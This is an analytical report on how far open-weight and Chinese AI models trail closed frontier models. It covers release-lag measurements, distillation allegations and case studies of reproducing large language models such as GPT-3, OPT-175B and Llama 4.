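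One case in the foreword is hard to reconcile with the finding. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level. Zhipu could not simply have bought access to Mythos Preview and trained on its answers, so copying a product on open sale cannot be the whole explanation. The case does not prove independent invention, though, because Zhipu might have obtained access illicitly or trained on other American models.

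### Whether followers can lead

Some who hold this view go further and argue that Chinese developers copy because they can't compete otherwise. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, calls China a "fast-following adversary" whose weaknesses exceed its abilities.

The heads of the leading labs have been more careful. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Altman told Bloomberg that its team was "very talented" but doubted that it had found a much more efficient way to build models, Windows Central reported. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a company statement that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier but could not make China equal or superior.

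Amodei's claim is plausible for a developer that only imitates other models. But a developer can start with abilities copied from other models and then do its own reinforcement learning, and starting with imitation doesn't limit what it might discover that way.

The argument in Anthropic's longer paper of May 2026, *2028*, does not depend on secret methods either. The paper credits Chinese labs with "world-class talent" and says a shortage of compute limits them. Like Ho, Anthropic expects the lab with more chips to keep finding more of the new methods, so followers would struggle to take the lead even if they knew everything the leaders know. Anthropic sells closed models and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it has no obvious interest in praising its rivals' researchers.

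Those who think follower labs can innovate usually point to innovations those labs have already made. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes the gain in R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on "swarms" of cooperating agents as homegrown. He wants Washington to punish labs that use fraud to extract outputs, but expects that stopping the extraction would slow Chinese progress without ending it. According to the scorecard, Epoch AI regards two of DeepSeek's published design changes, to the model's attention mechanism and its mixture of experts, as real innovations.

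An article from CEPA, another think tank, argues that the success of R1 and K3 proves the talent of Chinese researchers, whatever mix of distillation and original work went into them. That conclusion is premature because the two sides disagree about what that mix was. Published methods are better evidence, since other teams can test whether they work.

Even so, DeepSeek's methods show only that followers can invent. They made strong models cheaper to train and run, but DeepSeek's models still trailed the frontier. Publishing a method first also doesn't prove that DeepSeek found it first, since a closed lab may have been using something similar privately for a year. This uncertainty also weakens the secrets view, because outsiders cannot inspect the superior methods that its supporters say exist.

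### Evidence that would count against the view

The scorecard lists, in advance, two conditions that would reopen its verdict on Aschenbrenner. The first is that export controls or computing costs push open-weight models more than about 18 months behind for two generations of frontier models. This would do little to support his argument about secrets, because the cause would be chips. The second is a demonstration that open-weight models owe much of their performance to distillation, followed by a lasting block on distillation.

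Blocking distillation would also test the House committees' finding. If American labs stopped most distillation while the supply of chips held steady, and Chinese models still kept pace, the finding would look badly overstated. But the chip supply may not hold steady. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind because of export controls, domestic chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. With all three acting at once, a wider gap would not show how much of the earlier progress came from distillation.

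A leading lab could partly settle how valuable its secrets are, and how long they last, by publishing the full training recipe for a two-year-old model. If open-weight developers had already worked out most of it, the methods did not stay secret for long. If the recipe contained unfamiliar methods that would have saved them a tenfold increase in compute, Aschenbrenner was right about the value of secrets, even though he was wrong about open source.

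The claim that followers cannot lead would be disproved if an open-weight developer introduced a new kind of capability, as OpenAI did with o1, and the closed labs then took months to catch up. Kimi K3 did not do this. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment put the model about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Even if it had done better, the allegations that Moonshot extracted capabilities from American models would have left people disputing whose work it was.

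## How far behind open-weight models are

Both views make claims about time, so dates can test them. If the leading labs held secrets worth years, open-weight models should trail by years. If the know-how has spread, they should trail by little more than the time it takes to train and release a model. A short formula gives the lag:

L = D − T(S)

D is the day a developer publishes an open model's weights, S is that model's score on a test, and T(S) is the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least S on the same test.

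Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The first closed model to do as well was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, so:

L = 4 November − 1 September = 64 days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how many days major open-weight releases since May 2024 were behind closed models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 175. These are lags on the day of release, and they grow until a better open model appears. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model reached K3.1 Pro's score. An average over every day of the year is therefore higher than an average over release days.

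The choice of test can matter far more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, and found that DeepSeek V3 came out 9.8 months after Claude 3 Opus, the first closed model to score as high. By the scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, the first closed models to reach V3's level were o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, 105 days (about three and a half months) before V3. Artificial Analysis builds the Intelligence Index from today's hard tests, on which older models score so low that small differences can move the matching date by months.

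### Results on broad indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks and estimates how hard each benchmark is, so Epoch AI can compare models that took different tests. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in scores averaged 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

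Epoch AI measured the lag again in May 2026, using a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. The standard for catching up was lenient. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and an open model needed to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of the refits. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

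The longer figure fits the 8-point gap better. One analyst estimates that OpenAI's models have been gaining about 14.3 ECI points a year, and at that rate 8 points take between six and seven months. The rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that the gap widened, because the method changed and four months is well inside the first estimate's interval.

The ECI frontier has risen a lot since then. *The Epoch Brief* put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5.1 on this index too, the gap is 8 points again. It is probably wider, because the earlier Kimi K3 did worse on ECI than on Artificial Analysis's indexes.

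Cloutier and colleagues used a separate set of benchmarks for each of their three eras and ran most of the tests themselves. In the first era, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

Their claim that the time halves in each era is weakly supported. Three eras give only two ratios, and the second depends on which closed model is taken as the start of the agent era. Catching up took 4.8 months if that model is Opus 4.5, a little over half the 8.5 months for the reasoning era, but six months, or 70 per cent, if it is GPT-5.2. On Raschka's index, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview after 130 days, a little over four months. If that is the right figure for the reasoning era, catching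 up has not become faster since.

### Results on tests that are harder to train for

A public benchmark's questions may end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, or the developer may build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch AI says its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low partly for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests.

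In the spring of 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. The lag is measured separately for each score threshold, such as 40 per cent, as the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. By this measure, the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

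The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too large. People who run these tests often pay outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host lowers the models' scores. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised the closed models' scores.

Two government bodies have run their own tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. To combine the scores it used a model from the theory of school examinations:

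p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

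The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability in two ways. It sets models 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, and it has them attack simulated company networks over many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two open models that others had scored on general indexes, so the results can be set side by side:

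| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in DeepSeek's own report, as read by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
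| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lag is longer for both models on the governments' tests. Training for public tests is one likely cause, but the governments' tests were also harder. On CAISI's two non-public benchmarks, V4 scored 44 and 46 per cent, against 78 and 79 for GPT-5.5. On three mathematics contests, V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5, but both scored 96 per cent or more, which left little room for a gap to show even if neither had been trained for the contests.

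Other measures of hacking ability give similar lags. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a task unrelated to hacking, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

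These tests don't make clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking, though its length is better established. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. But its figures stop before any open model had time to match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and Barry's later estimate comes from a different index.

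### How far Kimi K3 was behind

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and sends each token to 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that China appeared to be "rapidly erasing" the American lead.

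*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compares K3's lag on the two indexes. On the Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 49 and 37 days earlier, so it trailed by about six weeks. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

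Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is unusually good at some of that work. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes it as the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of web-page code based on human preference, with 1,679 points against Fable 5's 1,631. It was much weaker in hard mathematics. According to scaling01, it scored lower on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, but 24 tested vision or agents and none tested hacking.

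The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in one simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

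It is also debatable how much K3's performance reflects its makers' skill. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected that K3 might be about as good as expected for a Kimi model of its size, after correcting for its unusually strong benchmark results.

The formula can measure the lag only after an open model has matched a closed one, so estimating how long a new ability will remain exclusive to closed models requires a forecast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161. Based on the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 expected one to reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

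The lag may already have turned out shorter than that forecast. Fable 5 has about the same ECI score as Mythos Preview, and K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on the Progress Index in November. If K3.1 Pro also scores higher than Fable 5 on ECI, catching up took seven months.

### Release lag and knowledge lag

Most independent estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier in general ability in 2026. A gap that short is hard to reconcile with secrets that keep rivals years behind. But a release date is a poor guide to when a team learned how to build a model, because the developer still has to train it, which takes longer with fewer chips, and may then spend time on safety tests or hold the finished model back.

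Let K be the knowledge lag, the time between the closed lab and the open developer knowing how to make a model of a given level. Let r be the length of each training run and h the time each developer holds the finished model before release. Then:

L = K + (r_open − r_closed) + (h_open − h_closed)

If the closed lab holds its model back for longer than the open developer does, the last bracket is negative and the release lag is shorter than the knowledge lag. A slower training run at the open developer lengthens the release lag.

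Closed labs have sometimes waited months to release a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek-V2 caught up about 14 months after GPT-4's release, or about 21 months after GPT-4's training ended. More recently, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The public got a model with a similar ECI score only when Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a wait of at least 105 days.

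Suppose that an open-weight model equal to Fable 5 had come out on 9 October, as soon as it was finished. The release lag would be 122 days, or four months. If the two training runs took equally long, then:

122 = K + 0 + (0 − 105)

K = 227 days

The knowledge lag, K, is seven and a half months, almost twice the release lag. If a shortage of chips made the open developer's run 60 days longer, K falls to 167 days, or five and a half months. If the run took 105 days longer, the two delays cancel and K equals the release lag of four months. Outsiders rarely know the length of either run, so they cannot work out the knowledge lag from the release lag alone.

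The same adjustment applies to real models. Ergo matched Fable 5's score on the Progress Index 175 days after Fable 5's release, but 280 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The 280-day figure assumes that the version staff used in February was already as good as the one Anthropic announced in April, which scaling01 could not confirm.

Limited release also makes the lag harder to measure. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) puts Zhipu's model about five months behind Mythos Preview in hacking, counting from the date Mythos Preview was announced. Counting from when staff first used Mythos Preview adds six weeks.

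Open-weight developers hold models back too, though usually more briefly. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai planned to wait about two weeks with GLM-5.3. These delays add slightly to the release lag but don't reflect any difference in knowledge.

The formula also assumes that the open developer reached the score by learning how to produce it, so it does not cover ability gained through distillation.

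## What attempts to reproduce published models have shown

Unlike release dates, attempts to reproduce a published model can sometimes distinguish missing know-how from a shortage of chips, or from ability gained through distillation. If a company publishes its recipe and a capable team with enough chips still cannot match the result, the team must have lacked something the recipe left out. Collins reasoned this way about gas lasers, which either work or don't. A language model can match another on ten tests and still disappoint its users, so deciding whether a reproduction has succeeded takes some care.

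### From GPT-3 to OPT-175B

GPT-3 is the best-studied case. OpenAI described the model in May 2020, kept the weights, and published its dimensions, its main training settings and an outline of its data. Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies covering nine models. The first team that set out to replicate GPT-3 and, in Cottier's judgement, succeeded was at Meta. It opened OPT-175B, which has the same 175 billion parameters, to researchers in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier's estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, show how much cheaper the copy was:

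| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the saving came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which could do this work up to six times as efficiently as the older V100 that OpenAI had used. Cottier also credits newly published methods and free software, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a large model across thousands of chips.

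The 23 months are a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy, because Meta's project took only 11 weeks and most of the delay came before it started. DeepMind, which was not trying to copy GPT-3, finished a better model called Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but were slower to see how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size.

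It is also unclear whether Meta succeeded. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) compared Meta's model with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and the results on the other three were too erratic to interpret. With examples, OPT did worse on average. People who had used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice, though by then OpenAI had improved the GPT-3 it sold. Cottier later wrote that he probably would not count OPT as a successful replication if he were starting the study again.

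If OPT did fall short, the most likely cause is data, so Meta may have lacked suitable training text more than skill. The team largely copied GPT-3's design and settings, but OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so Meta assembled its own. It collected about 180 billion tokens for a run planned around 300 billion, so the model trained on much of the text more than once. The team also dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection, partly because they made a small trial model unstable. Zhang and colleagues suspected that PaLM, a later Google model, did better than others of its kind mainly because its data was better and more varied.

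### How far money can replace skill

Cottier also asked how much computing a less experienced team would need to replicate GPT-3. In his model the budget B is:

B = K × Q × p × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and p is the list price of renting a chip for one operation. K is all the computing in the project, including tests and failed runs, divided by the computing in the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical top speed that it achieves. Skilled teams waste fewer runs, which lowers K, and keep their chips busier, which raises U.

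For GPT-3, Q is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have cost roughly $820,000 at 2022 list prices if the chips ran at top speed. Cottier's example of a leading lab has K = 2, D = 0.3 because it owns its chips, and U = 0.5:

B = 2 × $820,000 × 0.3 / 0.5 ≈ $1.0 million

His less experienced team has K = 5, rents chips at D = 0.63 and reaches U = 0.3:

B = 5 × $820,000 × 0.63 / 0.3 ≈ $8.6 million

Rethink Priorities concludes from examples like these that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with about $2 million. It also concludes that four people with $10 million could have done it if they had two years of full-time experience between them training models with at least a billion parameters.

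The second team in the example pays nearly nine times as much as the first. A factor of 2.1 comes from renting chips instead of owning them, which reflects wealth more than skill. The rest comes from inexperience, which raises the cost about fourfold through extra experiments (a factor of 2.5) and slower chips (a factor of 1.7). On these numbers, a lack of skill makes reproduction more expensive but not impossible, much as Dennis concluded about weapons programmes. A fourfold increase matters more at today's frontier, though. It added a few million dollars for GPT-3, but would add $300 million to a run that costs an expert team $100 million.

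The numbers for each team are guesses. Cottier calls the model simplistic and gives it a 70 per cent chance of being broadly right. The model also leaves out time, and he expected the less experienced team to need many more hours of work.

In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of the study, Cottier estimates that publishing every setting for a model like GPT-3 saves a copier between 1 and 20 per cent of the computing cost. That is far less than the fourfold difference in his example, which suggests that experience helped more than a complete list of settings would have.

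### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, a volunteer group, also formed in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3, according to its own history (*EleutherAI*, 2022). Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They trained models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, and in February 2022 they released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B. It was the largest model of its type that the public could download at the time, but it was clearly weaker than GPT-3, and EleutherAI never trained a full-sized copy.

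Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX, told Cottier that the team lacked compute more than talent. The cloud company CoreWeave had donated the chips, so the team could not just buy more. Cottier was only 65 per cent confident that more chips would have been enough, because people tend to underestimate how hard a larger training run is until they have done one.

The team's efficiency supports Black's view. It got 117 trillion operations a second out of each A100, about 80 per cent of Meta's best speed. But Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the team had tested less than it should have and had probably been a bit lucky. The team had also practised by training several smaller models first. If it needed luck to succeed at 20 billion parameters, it might not have managed 175 billion, even with enough chips.

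EleutherAI also lacked explicit knowledge that DeepMind published only weeks later, in March 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Using the new formula, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, could match GPT-3's prediction error with around 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the original figure. He estimated that EleutherAI had already used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP on GPT-NeoX, almost 90 per cent of that amount.

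So EleutherAI nearly had the computing power to match GPT-3 with a model smaller than the one it trained. It lacked the formula, which anyone could read once it was public, and a large enough collection of text, neither of which is tacit knowledge. Equal prediction error does not guarantee equal results on every task, so the smaller model might still have performed somewhat worse than GPT-3.

### What Meta's logbook records

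Meta published the 114-page logbook that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. It shows in unusual detail the work that a recipe leaves out, and the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* use it as their main example. The team had 1,024 chips for three months, which was not enough computing time to try many settings, so it stayed as close as it could to settings other teams had published. A bug in the code that divided calculations among the chips made some early runs useless. Later the engineers gave up on a full-scale attempt, run 11, and started another with different settings.

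Machines broke often during the final run. Over two months, Zhang and colleagues replaced more than 100 of them and restarted the run by hand at least 35 times. They estimate that the software restarted it at least another 70 times. At the speed Meta reported, the calculations should have taken about 33 days, but training lasted 56 or 63 days, depending on the source. *OPT-175B*, a technical note on the run, therefore estimates that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. The true figure may be higher, because Meta reported its best speed, and slower stretches would account for some of the extra days.

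According to the logbook, leaving the machines idle cost $2,500 an hour. If that covers the whole cluster, 23 extra days would have cost about $1.4 million, almost as much as Cottier estimated for the entire final run.

The other recurring problem was that the model's error would suddenly shoot up and keep rising. The engineers usually went back to a saved checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and tried again. Choosing the checkpoint was the hard part, and they found two signs that helped. The first was the loss scale, a number by which the software multiplies very small values so that the chips do not round them down to zero. It tended to collapse when a run was failing, so they looked for a checkpoint where it was still at least 1. They also looked for a checkpoint after which the signals in the model's last layer shrank instead of growing without limit.

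Other remedies worked less well. The team switched to a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. Resetting the loss scale only sometimes rescued the run.

A finished recipe leaves out this kind of judgement, but the engineers could describe much of it afterwards in a few sentences. Some of it was guesswork. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, wrote in a talk abstract that experiments at this scale can look "rather haphazard" because there is too little computing time to test every choice (in Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that experiments can use ten times as much computing as the final run. A team with more chips can test choices that a team with fewer has to make by instinct, so outsiders may mistake a shortage of compute for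 a lack of skill, or the reverse.

Software has since taken over some of this work. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in 2024, the run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and automation handled about 99 per cent of the recoveries. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course for people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models, teaches lessons from real runs, including how to set up automatic restarts. Such software and teaching make a once-scarce skill easier to obtain, as did the machines that replaced "golden hands" in DNA laboratories.

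### Small teams in 2025

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, shows how much a team outside the large companies can now do. Its technical report lists more than sixty authors. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, that took around 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Ai2 estimated that the whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

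The reasoning version of Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which was trained on about six times as many tokens. Lack of skill was evidently not Ai2's main limitation, at least for a model of this size. But both models were well behind the best closed models, and a team that can train a model with 32 billion parameters might still struggle to train one with a trillion. Ai2 also fine-tuned Olmo 3 partly on reasoning generated by other developers' models, so the result does not show that Ai2 could have trained a model to reason without that help.

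The other project, Marin, is an open effort led from Stanford University. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on chips that Google provided and ran into the same kind of error spikes as Meta had with OPT. The team tried several remedies during the run and eventually added a step to the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another, to stop certain values from growing too large. The team kept the existing weights, training stabilized, and the finished model did better than Ai2's previous model of the same size.

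Other researchers had published that remedy two years earlier, but Marin had trained a smaller model without it, so the team had some reason to think it was unnecessary. The technique was documented, but the team had to learn from practice when a run needs it. Microsoft's engineers built the technique into the model described below from the start.

### Microsoft teaches a model to reason

Several groups reproduced parts of DeepSeek-R1 during 2025, but many of them started from models that may have been trained on reasoning text. Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a cleaner test. Microsoft AI wanted to be sure that the model had learned its abilities instead of inheriting them from other models, so it used no text written by language models in pretraining and tried to filter out any that appeared in its sources. It then began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint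 that had not been trained on any examples of a model reasoning at length.

The model uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens with up to 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The formula puts its training compute at about 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice that of DeepSeek-V3 and less than three-quarters that of V4. The model scored 97 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Microsoft describes it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong model but not at the late-2026 frontier.

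Pretraining went far more smoothly than it had for OPT. The error jumped several times early on, but it came back down each time without anyone changing a setting. The engineers used the logs to trace the jumps mainly to computer code in the training text, which made the router send too many tokens to a few experts.

Reinforcement learning was harder. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them should calculate the same probabilities, but tiny differences in their arithmetic can build up until the model's performance collapses. Going back to an earlier checkpoint had worked for OPT, but here it often failed because the parameters had been damaged many steps before anyone could see it.

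The team worked around this by fine-tuning a healthy earlier checkpoint on about a million successful answers that the model had produced before it collapsed, then restarting reinforcement learning from there. Including answers from very early in the run made the new model worse, while using answers from only the last checkpoint left it with less variety to build on. Collapses became rarer as the engineers fixed the arithmetic and improved the training method.

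Microsoft has now published these lessons for other teams to read. Microsoft itself adapted a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek had described in 2024, and took its first prompt for eliciting reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 paper. Its work therefore showed that a well-equipped team could teach a model to reason without copying another model's answers, but not that the team could have done so before anyone had published a method.

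The report also describes a systematic way to test whether an improvement in a small model will carry over to a large one, which researchers otherwise judge from experience. Microsoft trained versions of each design at several sizes and adopted a change only if the results held up as the models grew. It found, for example, that DeepSeek's method for balancing the load among experts did about as well as an older method, as long as the software counted tokens across the whole batch. A lab without that experience can run the same tests if it has enough chips.

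Microsoft compared its pretrained model with open-weight rivals on four tests of how well a model predicts unseen text. Its model did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 but worse than DeepSeek-V4, which uses 1.4 times as many parameters per token. Microsoft had used the same tests to guide its design choices, so the comparison probably favours its model somewhat. DeepSeek-V4 still did better, which suggests that Microsoft had no large secret advantage in pretraining.

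### Why Llama 4 disappointed

Meta had trained three generations of Llama models by the time it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it had far more chips than any of the teams above except Microsoft's. Yet the two Llama 4 models it released, Scout and Maverick, fell short of expectations. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token. Meta reported training Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-thirds as much as DeepSeek-V3. Meta used much more compute to train a third model, Behemoth, which uses 288 billion parameters per token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, that took 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about sixteen times as much as V3. Meta used Behemoth to help train Maverick but never released it.

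First-hand accounts of what went wrong are mostly about testing and management. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, where it came second. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the group responsible, denied that his group had trained the models on test questions and said that the services hosting them needed time to set them up properly.

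Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun ran a separate research laboratory and had left Meta by the time he spoke, so he was close to the events but not a neutral witness.

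Neither account explains why the models were weak to begin with. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that partway through the run the Behemoth team had changed how the router assigned tokens to experts, and that the team had struggled with data from a new web crawler. If that is right, Meta made technical as well as managerial mistakes.

The two kinds of mistake may be related. An Interconnects post on managing training teams says that large teams create internal politics, while good models depend on honest reports from the people training them. According to the post, projects go wrong when leaders impose a technical decision that the experiments do not support, or delay a release until their own group has contributed. The post does not mention Llama 4, but it says Meta still seemed to be looking for a culture that would make full use of its talent and resources.

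Bad organisation therefore explains Llama 4's problems better than a lack of compute or skilled individuals does, and data may also have contributed. But organisation and know-how are hard to separate. Groups learn by working together whose judgement to trust and when to abandon a bad idea, and Meta could not get that knowledge by buying more chips. After the release, Meta recruited heavily from its rivals, which suggests that its leaders thought the company also lacked the right people.

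### Contact between teams and unseen failures

None of these teams relied on written sources alone. Biderman told Cottier that EleutherAI's members had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Susan Zhang worked on scaling up reinforcement learning systems at OpenAI before joining Meta. Microsoft AI had hired most of the staff of Inflection, a company that trained its own language models, and it later hired people from DeepMind. This is consistent with what Collins found about lasers. But contact with experienced researchers seems to have been easy to get, since even a group of volunteers had it. It may be harder to get now that the leading labs share less.

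The sample is also biased towards success, so it shows that capable newcomers can succeed but not how often they do. Teams that fail to train a good model often say nothing, and hardly any teams publish a logbook like Meta's. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that nobody had built a publicly known model like GPT-3 within two years without the involvement of a well-funded AI company, but he could not say how many others had tried.

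The targets were also fairly easy. Meta was copying a two-year-old model. Ai2, Marin and Microsoft built on methods that other developers had already published, though they did not set out to copy a particular model. None of these cases shows how quickly a team could match a new closed model when nobody outside the leading lab has published a working method.

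## What open weights, papers and code teach other developers

Ai2, Marin and Microsoft all started from work that other developers had released. How much developers can learn from a release depends on what it includes. A complete release would have the seven parts below, but open-weight developers usually publish only the first three and some of the fourth.

| Part of a release | What another developer can do with it | What it leaves open |
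|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, study it and train it further | How the maker arrived at those values |
| Architecture file | Build an untrained model of the same shape | Why the maker chose that shape |
| Technical report | Copy the methods and settings it describes | Whatever the maker left out |
| Training code | Run the same calculations without rewriting the software | Which data to feed it, and what to do when a run fails |
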